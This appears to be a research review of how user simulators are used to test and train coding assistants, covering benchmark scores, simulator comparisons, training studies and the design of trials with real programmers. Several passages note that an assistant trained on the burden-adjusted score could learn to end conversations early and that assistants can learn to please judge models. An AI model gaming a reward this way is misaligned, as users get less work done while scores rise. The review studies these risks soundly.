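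One recorded user wanted a small change to a command-line tool. The session produced four intents.

| Intent | Criteria | When the simulated user can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Print the help text if the command gets an argument without a flag | The help text appears, and other uses of the command work as before | In the opening request |
| Put the change on a new branch | The new branch contains all the changes | At any time |
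| Review the change | The agent reviews it and gives a verdict | After the first intent is satisfied |
| Explain why the help text appears | The command prints a short hint, and adding it is a small change | Only if a review suggests it |

The last intent is reactive. In one replay, the new agent reviewed its work without suggesting a hint, and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay, the same agent suggested an explanation in its review, and the simulated user asked for it.

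After each agent turn, a language model judges which criteria and conditions the agent has met. An ordinary program then updates each intent's state. An intent is blocked until its conditions are met, then open, and then raised once the simulated user has mentioned it. The user can also drop an intent, or abandon it after four turns without progress. A language model then chooses what to ask for next and writes the request in the recorded user's style, following a profile of traits such as message length, capitalization and whether they say "please".

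The criteria may require a particular approach only if the user asked for it or explicitly accepted it. This should avoid the fault OpenAI found in many SWE-bench tests, which reject correct code for using the wrong function name. But the simulated user also ignores anything the real user never reacted to. If a new agent fills the code with pointless comments, the simulated user won't object unless the real user reacted to comments in the recording.

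### The burden-adjusted score

*SWE-WhatIf* combines the result and the user's effort in one number. Let *s* be the share of goals that the agent met, and let *n*(real) and *n*(sim) be the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. The burden-adjusted score is

*s* × (*n*(real) + 1) / (*n*(sim) + 1).

Suppose an agent meets 80 per cent of the goals in a session where the real user sent five follow-ups. The score is 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.60 if the simulated user has to send seven, and 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.20 if three are enough. An agent can score above 1 because the formula gives credit for needing fewer follow-ups than the recorded agent did.

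The formula can give a higher score to an agent that does less. In the same session, meeting half the goals with one follow-up gives 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.50, while meeting all of them with five follow-ups gives 1.00. This should be uncommon in testing, because a simulated user with unmet requests usually keeps asking. If the formula were used as a training reward, the assistant would have a strong incentive to find ways to end the conversation early. The formula also counts a one-word reply the same as a long explanation and leaves out the time spent reading.

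Scores on different groups of tasks aren't comparable either. Claude Opus 5.5 met 71.9 per cent of the goals on tasks without reactive intents and 55.4 per cent on tasks with them, but its burden-adjusted score was higher on the second group (85.0 against 79.4, with scores multiplied by 100). The real users probably sent more messages in the second group's sessions, which raises the score of any agent that replays those sessions.

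### How the simulators compare

*SWE-WhatIf* compares its simulator with three others on 89 sessions. In the replication test, each simulator writes the developer's next reply at points in the recorded conversation, and a language model rates how similar it is to the real one. The robustness test repeats this with the messages paraphrased and some of them merged.

Adaptation is harder to test because nobody knows what the real user would have said to a different agent. The researchers therefore instruct one agent to repeat actions that the real user objected to and another to avoid them. With a good simulator, the agent that avoids them should get the higher burden-adjusted score. The table gives that agent's win rate, counting a tie as half a win, so 50 per cent would mean that the simulator didn't distinguish the two agents.

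| Simulator | Similarity, recorded sessions (0–100) | Similarity, rewritten sessions (0–100) | Win rate of the better agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the user's goals | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1 |
| SWE-Interact | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6 |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3 |

Only SWE-WhatIf's win rate was significantly above chance. Its advantage in similarity is small, and even its score of 49.1 corresponds to only about 3 on the judge's 1-to-5 scale. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SWE-Interact, which had no access to the agent's files and used requirements taken from SWE-WhatIf's own model.

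The researchers then looked for four kinds of error in the adaptation replays. A premature message asks for something earlier than the real user did, and an extra message asks for work the user never wanted. A passive message lets the agent continue where the real user stepped in, and an omission leaves out a request that still applies. The table shows the percentage of replays with at least one error of each kind.

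| Simulator | Premature | Extra | Passive | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the user's goals | 77.5 | 64.0 | 1.7 | 18.5 |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4 | 70.2 | 3.4 | 23.6 |
| SWE-Together | 12.9 | 44.9 | 96.1 | 35.4 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1 | 52.2 | 5.6 | 21.3 |

An assistant would therefore learn something different from each simulator. SWE-Together's user mostly accepts whatever the agent does when no recorded message fits, so an assistant could make new kinds of mistakes without being corrected. SWE-Together's correction counts may be too low for the same reason. SWE-Interact's user often asks for another check or a pasted list of changes, and an assistant might learn to provide these to people who don't want them. SWE-WhatIf has the best balance, but over half of its replays still contain a request that the real user never made. A language model assigned these labels, which agreed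 substantially but not perfectly with a human labeller's.

### Do the replays match real users' judgments?

*SWE-WhatIf* ranks five models by their burden-adjusted scores on 58 tasks and compares the result with Agent Arena, which ranks models from real users' sessions. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.80. Against Agent Arena, it was 0.60 for SWE-Together's ranking and 0.53 for that of DeepSWE, a benchmark with no user.

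Five models form ten pairs. A τ of 0.80 means that two rankings agree on nine pairs, and 0.60 means that they agree on eight, so SWE-WhatIf's advantage over SWE-Together is one pair. Each model also attempted each task only once. The result is encouraging, but adding one more model or repeating the runs could easily reverse it.

In a separate study, 16 people who use coding agents each supplied one of their own sessions and read replays in which a simulated user worked with three unnamed agents. They marked 49 per cent of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38 per cent as partly like them and 13 per cent as not like them. Thirteen agreed that the simulated user asked for things and reacted as they would. Five found it wordier or more formal than themselves, and three said that it kept insisting on something they would have let go.

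After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 participants ranked the agents differently than they had expected, and 12 said that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. This shows that replays can change people's minds, but not that the new rankings were better. The replays had at most three turns and ran in partly reconstructed projects without installed dependencies, and the study didn't observe the participants' own work afterwards.

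Huang and colleagues compared the content of simulated and real follow-ups. In 171 replays where both the real and the simulated developer had something to add, 60 per cent of the follow-ups matched fully, 30 per cent partly and 11 per cent not at all. A good match is unsurprising because their simulator had a summary of everything the real developer asked for. These figures also leave out replays in which the simulated developer added nothing, which happened about 70 per cent of the time in their main comparison.

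### Other ways to control a simulated user

*SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user a confidence score that rises and falls with the agent's work. The session ends if the score reaches zero, as if the user had switched to another product. The paper also derives four personas from SWE-chat and uses them on the same tasks. Averaged over 13 models, agents passed 78.5 per cent of the tests for new functions when the simulated user was a software architect and 23.0 per cent when it was a non-coder. That difference is more than twice the gap between the best and worst models, but it may be exaggerated because the simulator can run the task's tests, and an architect can turn the results into more precise corrections than a non-coder can.

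In *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026), a second model checks each message from the simulated user before the agent sees it, and sends it back if it doesn't fit the task or the assigned role. One role, the mind changer, is supposed to reverse the goal, but in the paper's example the simulated user changes only how the agent should fix a bug. The bug stays the same, presumably because the benchmark's tests still check for the original fix. The pilot has 11 tasks, too few to compare the roles.

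A simulator that has seen the solution may reveal it. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) avoids this by showing its simulator only the text of the original issue, without the solution or tests. The simulator also checks its own replies for invented facts, such as a claim to have run code. However, its personas are handwritten, so it has no record of a real user to match.

### Using these simulators for training

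The makers of these simulators built them to test assistants. Training would put much more pressure on their weaknesses.

Overfitting is an obvious risk because SWE-Together has too few tasks to fill two training batches of the size used in *InfoPO*, which is 64 tasks. After repeated training on the same tasks, an assistant could learn that the user in one repository will want a new branch and the user in another will want a hint, and provide both regardless of what the user says. Testing on held-out sessions wouldn't fully expose this if they came from the same developers or repositories as the training sessions. It would be safer to hold out all sessions from some developers and projects.

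The recordings also contain reactions to the mistakes of older agents. A newer assistant will make different mistakes, and a simulated user with no recorded reactions to them will often let them pass. Training could then increase the faults that the recorded users never had a chance to complain about.

Cost limits how many different simulated users an assistant can train with. In SWE-Interact, a conversation with Opus 4.8 cost $11.80 on average. At that price, the 320 conversations in one *InfoPO* batch would cost about $3,800. A company training its own model would pay for computing power instead, but the conversations would be just as long.

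Recorded sessions can contain passwords, private code and personal details, even when the repository is public. Somebody could also use a model of one developer's goals and writing style to imitate that person without their consent. Huang and colleagues also warn against using profiles of developers for surveillance or performance reviews. In the study with 16 users, the researchers deleted the sessions and the models built from them once the replays were ready. Removing the data would be much harder after training, because deleting the files doesn't remove what the assistant has learned from them.

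## Whether gains made with simulators carry over to people

The direct way to test training with a simulator is to let people use both the trained assistant and the version from before that training. Few researchers have done this, and most of them had people write blog posts or stories, not programs. Testing the trained assistant with another simulator is cheaper and more common, but a gain found that way may disappear with real users.

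### An experiment that changed only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of one assistant, changing only the simulator each copy practised with. The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a very small open model, and the simulators all ran on a larger model from the same family. They mainly compared a role-played simulator with a learned one based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Each practice conversation had at most five rounds. Two language models then scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward.

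The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant worked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the reply they preferred, and the conversation continued from it.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-played simulator, against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
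| Trained with the learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against trained with the role-played one | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the role-played simulator raised the judges' score for the assistant from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. But participants chose the trained assistant's replies hardly more often than the untrained assistant's. The interval allows for a small improvement, but not one as large as the 20-point rise might suggest.

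Training with the learned simulator produced a real but modest gain, since participants still preferred the untrained assistant about two times in five. They often described the replies of the assistant trained this way as natural and attentive to context, though some found them too long. They found the replies of the assistant trained with the role-played simulator thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

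The side-by-side design probably understates the benefit of good conversation. Both assistants continued from the chosen reply, so if one asked a useful question, the other could use the answer too. A participant who spent a whole session with one assistant might have noticed a larger difference.

The learned simulator also started each conversation with a real user's first message, while the role-played one wrote its own. Suh and colleagues separated the effect of the first message from that of the simulator itself on WildBench, a benchmark that uses language models to check each reply in 1,024 real conversations against a list of requirements. The table gives each trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one.

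| Simulator used in training | Win rate on WildBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Role-played | 55.4 |
| Role-played, with real opening messages | 59.9 |
| Role-played, with real opening messages and personas | 61.3 |
| Learned, with real opening messages | 68.4 |

Real opening messages account for about a third of the gap between the top and bottom rows. The people in the writing study tried only the assistant from the top row, so their verdict applies to the simplest kind of role-played simulator. We don't know whether they would have noticed an improvement with the two better versions.

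A larger model helped only the learned simulator. With personas, the role-played simulator gave win rates of 61.3 per cent on the original model, 60.0 on a newer model of the same size and 63.3 on one more than twice as large. None of these differences is significant. Learned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 per cent. Almost all of that improvement came from the last step, so these results don't yet establish a steady trend. A larger model could plausibly learn more from real users' messages, and the larger simulators did predict unseen messages better. WildBench may favour the learned simulators a little, because its conversations come from the same collection as their training data, though from a part the researchers set aside.

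### Coding and debugging prompts

On WildBench's coding and debugging tasks, the assistant trained with the learned simulator did not differ significantly from the one trained with the role-played simulator. The two also did not differ significantly on mathematics, but the assistant trained with the learned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements on creative writing and 10.2 points more on editing. On requirements about whether code was correct, it did not differ significantly from the untrained assistant either.

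Suh and colleagues suggest that success on problems with a correct answer depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve them, so good conversation can help less. This is plausible for questions people paste into a chatbot, such as why a loop never ends. It is less convincing for the late-fee function, where an excellent programmer would still fail without asking about the grace period.

WildBench also can't show much of the benefit of asking clarifying questions. It scores only the assistant's next reply in a supplied conversation, so the user never answers the question. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same limit applied to creative writing, where the simulators made a difference.

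The reward may matter more. This training never ran any code, and the judges scored general helpfulness. If a judge scores plausible but wrong code as highly as correct code, training does little to make an assistant's code more correct. When the reward came from tests, as in SWEET-RL and InfoPO, small models improved greatly on ColBench, even though a role-played simulator answered their questions. Those gains were with simulated developers, but they suggest that Qwen2.5-3B's small size isn't the only reason for its lack of progress on code.

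Model size could also matter because a 3-billion-parameter model makes so many programming errors that better conversation may hardly affect its results. Current assistants make fewer, and in the misalignments that Tang and colleagues collected from real sessions, violated instructions and misread requests were each more common than faulty code. Better practice in conversation might therefore help a strong coding assistant more than it helped the 3-billion-parameter model. The WildBench result is weak evidence against this, because it comes from a small model, single replies and rewards that didn't depend on working code.

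### CollabLLM's writers and its simulated programmers

An earlier study had found that training with a role-played simulator did help people. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the user. To score a reply, they simulated the next few turns several times and averaged the results of

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score,

where λ sets the penalty for length and a language model judges qualities such as engagement. A question that scores nothing by itself can therefore earn credit for what its answer makes possible.

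In the paper's user study, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a document with the trained assistant, the original model, or the original model with a prompt to ask more questions. Of those who used the trained assistant, 56.9 per cent rated their document 9 to 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3 per cent of those who used the original model. The paper reports a 17.6 per cent rise in satisfaction, which seems to be the percentage-point difference between these shares. Users of the trained assistant also finished 10.4 per cent faster than users of the original model.

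GPT-4o-mini also played the user in CollabLLM's coding tests, so no people took part. Training raised the pass rate from 9.3 per cent to between 11.7 and 14.0 per cent, depending on the method, while prompting the original model to ask questions raised it to 11.0 per cent. The paper's only evidence from people is about writing.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a version trained on coding would ask sensible questions on other kinds of task. On a set of reading questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent before training, and on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent. Training on coding therefore led it to ask more often on a new task both when clarification was needed and when it wasn't, and the unnecessary questions would waste a programmer's time.

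CollabLLM's success with writers is hard to reconcile with the 50.6 per cent that Suh and colleagues found, particularly since they reused its simulator prompt and modelled their user study on it. However, CollabLLM's training included editing documents, which is close to what its participants then did, while Suh and colleagues trained on general conversation. CollabLLM also used a larger assistant, penalised long replies and kept each participant with one assistant throughout. Any of these differences could explain the gap. DiscoverLLM, which also trained its assistant with a simulated user, found a small improvement in ratings in a study with 75 writers.

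Training with a role-played simulator can probably help real users when the training tasks closely resemble their work. That gives little reason to expect gains from ColBench to carry over, because the assistant there writes a single new function with no repository to read.

### Customer-service agents trained with personas

Making a simulated user less cooperative may also help. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used Persona Policies, its method for evolving realistic personas, to train customer-service agents. It fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 4 on successful conversations with the default simulator and another on a mixture that included conversations with the personas. In a blind test, 36 people held 239 chats with the two agents about shop orders and airline bookings.

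| | Default simulator only | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (%) | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| Users thought the task was complete (%) | 56.0 | 62.6 |
| Unwanted actions (%) | 18.6 | 10.2 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The paper describes the first row as a gain of 23 per cent, which is a relative increase; the difference is 6.9 percentage points. If the chats were evenly divided and independent, a 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +19 points. The real uncertainty could be larger, because each person took part in several chats. After adjusting for the mix of tasks, the researchers estimate that personas roughly doubled the odds of success. Without that adjustment, the odds were only about 40 per cent higher.

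The drop in unwanted actions may help programmers more than the rise in success, if it also happens with code. But chats also got longer, and the burden on users depends on both the number of unwanted actions and the length of the chat.

On-screen cards, updated by a language model, suggested what participants should say next and sometimes how they should behave, and the system revealed the facts of the task a few at a time. Participants could ignore the suggestions, but their conversations were probably more like simulated ones than a real customer's would be.

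The experiment also had no untrained agent for comparison, so it can show that one kind of simulated practice was better than another, but not that either was better than no practice. The researchers did not train a coding assistant with their simulated developers.

### Testing with another simulator

Most researchers check for overfitting by testing the assistant with a simulator that wasn't used in training. Suh and colleagues ran this test in addition to their study with people, so their results show how informative the cheaper test is. The scores below are the judges' ratings out of 100.

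| Simulator used for testing | Untrained | Trained with the role-played simulator | Trained with the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the learned simulator did as well as the other assistant with the simulator that assistant had trained with, and much better with the two learned simulators. The researchers fine-tuned the second learned simulator on later WildChat conversations and did not use it to train either assistant. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulators make conversations easier.

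The assistant trained with the role-played simulator gained 20.0 points with that simulator and 11.9 with the second learned simulator, which was held out of training. About 60 per cent of its gain therefore carried over, by the definition of transfer used for people. The writers in the study, however, showed no clear preference for this assistant over the untrained version. Results with the held-out simulator correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer, but did not predict this lack of a clear preference.

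The judges may explain part of this. The same two language models scored the replies in training and in these tests, so an assistant that had learned to get high scores from them would keep that advantage with any simulator. People wrote their own messages and also judged the replies by their own standards. On WildBench, with different judges, the assistant trained with the role-played simulator beat the untrained one only 55.4 per cent of the time, which is closer to the result with people.

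Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, ran a much broader test with held-out simulators. They trained a simulator on human conversations, some of which included people's explanations of why they sent each message, and rewarded it for 13 realistic behaviours, such as gradually changing the requirements. They trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested both with nine other simulators in eight environments. The agent trained with the MIMESIS simulator did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. Adding advice from a model that could read the simulated user's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1.

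Such a consistent result makes it unlikely that the agent had merely learned one simulator's habits. But five of the nine test simulators were general-purpose models playing a user, and these can share the same faults. For example, Phan and colleagues found that a GPT-5.5 agent's success rate on tau-bench was about 20 points higher with three leading models playing the customer than with real people. An agent could do well with many simulators because they all give clear explanations. The nine-simulator comparison also leaves out the untrained agent, and no people tried the trained ones. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback (2026)* does include an untrained assistant, and assistants trained with each of its simulators beat it on WildBench, but that test had no human participants either.

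Hiding parts of a simulated user's replies is a simple way to make the simulator harder to work with. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each sentence of the replies a 40 per cent chance of being replaced with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated user continued as if the agent had received everything. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter agent completed retail tasks and travel or restaurant bookings.

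| Training | Retail, full replies (%) | Retail, masked (%) | Bookings, full replies (%) | Bookings, masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| With full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| With masked replies | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Masked replies made the tasks harder, but training with them gave no clear advantage. The agent trained with full replies gained 7.2 points on ordinary retail tasks and 9.2 on masked ones, so its gain carried over to a more difficult user. On booking tasks, prompting agents to ask more made them ask five times as often after a masked reply but changed their success rate by less than two points.

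Bao and colleagues improved the results of masked practice by changing the training method. They had the agent write down what the task needed, what was missing and what it had tried, then compared different attempts that had reached the same point. A 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 76.8 per cent of masked booking tasks, against 72.0 per cent with standard reinforcement learning. Making a simulated developer terse or forgetful may therefore be of little use unless the training method can also identify which replies dealt well with the missing information.

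A smaller test compared agents trained with simulators of two sizes. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with its own simulator, but after eight the order had reversed. The result of a single test with another simulator can therefore depend on when training stops. No people took part in any of these tests, so even a consistent result would only show how agents perform with simulated customers.

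Held-out simulators are still useful. An assistant that fails with a simulator it wasn't trained with has probably learned something too narrow, and this test costs far less than recruiting programmers. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the second simulator may share the first one's faults and researchers usually score both by the same rule. Claims about real users need separate tests with real users, as Zhou and colleagues conclude from their tau-bench study.

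### Evidence from programmers

The closest evidence on simulated practice in programming comes from *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, in which Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded what 1,246 professional developers did in their code editors over three days. They studied assistants that try to predict what a developer wants next from actions such as opening files and editing code. For each real recording, they also had a language model generate a simulated one of the same length from a description of the same developer.

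The simulated developers worked much more directly than the real ones. They mostly edited and moved between files, while real developers spent much of their time selecting and reading code, opened files they didn't need and undid their own changes. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on each kind of recording and tested them on recordings of real developers. The table shows the percentage of intentions that each model predicted correctly.

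| Training data | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 2.24 | 1.84 |
| Simulated only | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.32 |
| Real only | 5.84 | 4.93 | 3.76 |
| Simulated, then real | 7.63 | 6.52 | 5.21 |

Training on simulated developers alone made all three models slightly worse at predicting real ones. The drop for each model is only about four of the 759 test cases, so the lack of improvement is more certain than the harm. The bottom row shows that training on simulated developers did help when training on real data followed it. The models may have learned the form of the task from the simulated developers, then used the real recordings to correct what they had learned about how people behave.

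These models were trained to copy examples, not to earn rewards from tests while interacting with a simulator. Li and colleagues also split the recordings by date, so the same developers and projects probably appear in both the training and test data, which would favour training on real recordings. No developers used the trained models. Still, it could be worth training conversational assistants in the same order, first with cheap simulated developers and then on real sessions.

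Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, had programmers use a trained coding assistant. Their method, Empower, teaches the assistant to end a suggestion where the next piece of code becomes hard to predict, leaving that decision to the programmer. It trains on programming problems with solutions written by a language model, and needs no simulated conversation or tests.

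Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was a trained Llama-3.1-8B and the other the untrained model with a limit on the length of its suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for the untrained one, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant made shorter suggestions and fewer of them, about 208 per person compared with 333.

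With a simulated programmer, an assistant trained by the same method had more than twice the success rate of the best alternative. The study with people has no comparable figure for problems solved, so we can't calculate how much of that gain transferred. The simulated tests also used a strict limit on how uncertain a suggestion could be, while the main study used a much looser one, which people in a pilot study tended to prefer. If Ellis and colleagues had relied on the simulated results alone, they might have given programmers a version they liked less.

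### The comparison that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have randomly assigned programmers to use either an assistant trained with a simulated developer and test rewards or the same assistant without that training. Existing studies each cover only part of that comparison.

| Study | Programming task | Practice with a simulated user | Reward from tests | People used the trained assistant | Untrained version compared |
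|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET-RL and InfoPO on ColBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suh and colleagues, writing study | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, writing study | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, coding tests | Yes | Yes | In part | No | Yes |
| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Simulated recordings only | No | No | Yes |
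| Ellis and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Even together, the rows don't show whether training with simulated developers helps real programmers. The writing studies suggest that simulated practice can help people, and the ColBench results show that it can raise test scores. But programmers can be stricter than writers about small errors and less willing to answer questions, and none of the writing studies used tests as the reward. The effect on programmers could be larger than on writers, or it could be negative.

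Companies that make coding assistants may have run the comparison privately, since they have both versions of the model and plenty of users. Academic researchers find it harder to recruit participants, and Suh and colleagues chose writing partly because most people can do it without special training. Studies with 14 to 18 programmers have found large differences between tools, but a preference as slight as the 58 per cent among writers would be easy to miss in a group that small.

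## Designing a study with real programmers

Testing an assistant with both simulated and real developers does not always measure transfer. In *ToM-SWE*, for example, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) pair a coding agent with a second agent that studies the user's earlier sessions and suggests what the user probably wants. They tested the pair first with simulated developers and then with real ones.

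| | Simulated developers | Real developers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | GPT-5, playing 15 profiles drawn from 453 real sessions | 17 professionals, over three weeks |
| Tasks | 500 from SWE-bench Verified | Their own daily work |
| Comparison | The same agent without the adviser | None |
| Result | 59.7 per cent of tasks solved, against 18.1 | 86.2 per cent of 174 suggestions accepted, some after changes |

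These figures are for Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4 and 13.5 per cent instead.) With the adviser, the simulated developers rated their satisfaction at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 2.57 without it.

The 86 per cent doesn't confirm the simulated result, because a developer can agree with a typical suggestion, such as "keep your code edit minimal", and still throw away the code that follows. No developer worked without the adviser, so we also can't tell how much of the 41.6-point gain carried over to people. Zhou, Chen and colleagues chose an observational study to keep the work realistic, and they make no broad claims about productivity.

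Switching the adviser off in a random half of the 209 sessions would have provided a comparison without losing the realism. If developers had also reported whether they kept the code, 209 sessions would probably have been enough to detect a difference of about 18 points, less than half the simulated gain.

### Which assistants to compare

A study of simulator training needs three versions of one assistant. The initial and simulator-trained versions provide the scores needed to calculate transfer. The third version trains for the same number of steps on the same tasks and tests as the simulator-trained one, but reads the full specification at the start and has no one to talk to. This version is needed because almost any extra coding practice could make the assistant slightly more helpful to programmers, and that gain shouldn't be attributed to the simulator. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*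 similarly matched its two customer-service agents on amount of data, number of training steps and settings.

The study should also test each version with the simulator used in training and with one not used in training, because an agent can perform better with the simulator it trained with, as Bao and colleagues found.

The table shows invented results, as the percentage of tasks for which a reviewer would accept the final code.

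| Version | Training simulator | Held-out simulator | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Extra training without a simulator | 50 | 51 | 56 |
| Trained with the simulator | 64 | 57 | 60 |

Simulator training raised acceptance by 24 points with the training simulator and by 10 with programmers, so about 42 per cent of the gain transferred. But extra training without a simulator raised acceptance with programmers by 6 points. Conversation practice therefore added only 4 points with programmers, compared with 14 with the training simulator.

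All three versions of the assistant should be built from a strong current model. Otherwise, programmers who can use a better assistant outside the study will save their difficult work for it, and the study will measure only the easy tasks.

### Where the tasks come from

The simplest design gives everyone the same task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial of GitHub Copilot in which every programmer wrote a small web server in JavaScript. This removes differences between tasks, and a simulator can do the same task for comparison.

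It is hard to tell participants what program they want without also scripting their answers. Suppose each participant gets a sheet with the rules for late fees. When the assistant asks about a grace period, they look at the sheet and type "two days", which is what ColBench's simulator does. They always know the answer, they have no reason to change their minds, and some will paste the whole sheet into the first message. A gain in such a study would show that training transfers to people acting as simulators.

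*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reveals the facts a few at a time, which keeps participants from pasting them all into the assistant at once, but the facts still come from the researchers. Suh and colleagues let writers choose a topic they knew. A study of programmers can improve on this by asking them to bring work from their own projects.

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, observed what people contribute when they do this. Nineteen Microsoft employees used Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in open-source projects they had worked on before. The researchers looked for expert knowledge in the prompts, meaning information the agent couldn't have learned from the issue or the test output, such as "Usually we don't set an upperbound." It appeared in 49 per cent of prompts that asked for a new change and 65 per cent of those that asked to refine one. Participants with a sheet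 of rules would have had little of this knowledge to give.

Programmers who bring their own tasks can also choose ones that suit the assistant. Becker, Rush and colleagues limited this problem in the METR trial whose participants were slower with AI (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They had each developer list tasks and forecast how long each would take before a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed.

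That worked less well when METR repeated the trial from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

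| Developers in the repeat trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers these figures very weak evidence about the size of the speedup and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates an overall speedup of 6 per cent, which rises to 20 per cent under assumptions chosen to favour large effects among the missing tasks and developers.

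A comparison of three assistants avoids most of this trouble, because nobody has to work without one. The researchers should still settle the list of tasks in advance. Each programmer could list 15 tasks of about an hour, with a one-line description and a time estimate for each, and the researchers could then randomly assign five to each assistant.

The simulators need a hidden specification for the same tasks. Asking programmers to write one beforehand would make them settle questions they normally leave open, which is the same problem as with the sheet of rules. The researchers can write it after the session, using the transcript, the final code and a short interview, and then run the simulators on a copy of the repository from before the session. The specification will include things the programmer discovered during the session, so the simulated task will be easier than the real one, but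 this is true for all three versions, so the gains should still be roughly comparable.

### Participants and blinding

The researchers should recruit from several companies and projects, include both new and experienced users of coding agents, and report each group's results separately. Kumar and colleagues recruited from a single company, which was promoting AI products at the time, and most of their participants had never used an agent like Cursor's.

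A couple of unrecorded practice sessions will let people learn the interface, so that the first assistant they use isn't at a disadvantage. A much longer warm-up is probably unnecessary, since Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement during developers' first 50 hours with Cursor.

In METR's trials, developers knew whether they were using AI, and several said that being in the study led them to overuse it. Three versions of one assistant can have the same name, interface and speed. Participants may well notice that one asks more questions, but they needn't know which one the researchers trained or hope will do best. The reviewers and the staff who help participants shouldn't know either. Asking participants to guess at the end will show whether the blinding worked.

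Researchers should also let participants give up on the assistant. Kumar and colleagues told their participants to try to use the assistant for everything, after some people in the pilot had switched to editing by hand and never gone back. That made sense for studying conversations with an agent, but a comparison of assistants should also measure whether people stop using them.

### Side by side, in turn or in separate groups

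| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side: several assistants answer each message | Can detect slight preferences | All the assistants benefit from one assistant's good question |
| Crossover: each person uses the assistants in turn | Differences between people largely cancel out | Habits from one assistant carry over to the next |
| Between people: each person uses one assistant throughout | No carryover | Needs many more people |

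Any of these can take place in a laboratory or in the field, during ordinary work. Field studies include real deadlines and interruptions, but researchers have less control over what people do. The side-by-side design that Suh and colleagues used suits short texts, but with coding agents, the programmer would have to read and test several sets of changes after every message, which programmers don't normally do.

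A crossover study needs fewer programmers than one with separate groups, but carryover is a serious concern. A programmer who has spent a week answering the trained assistant's questions about edge cases may start to mention edge cases without being asked. If that programmer then switches to the initial assistant, it will get better requests than it otherwise would have, and the benefit of training will look smaller than it is.

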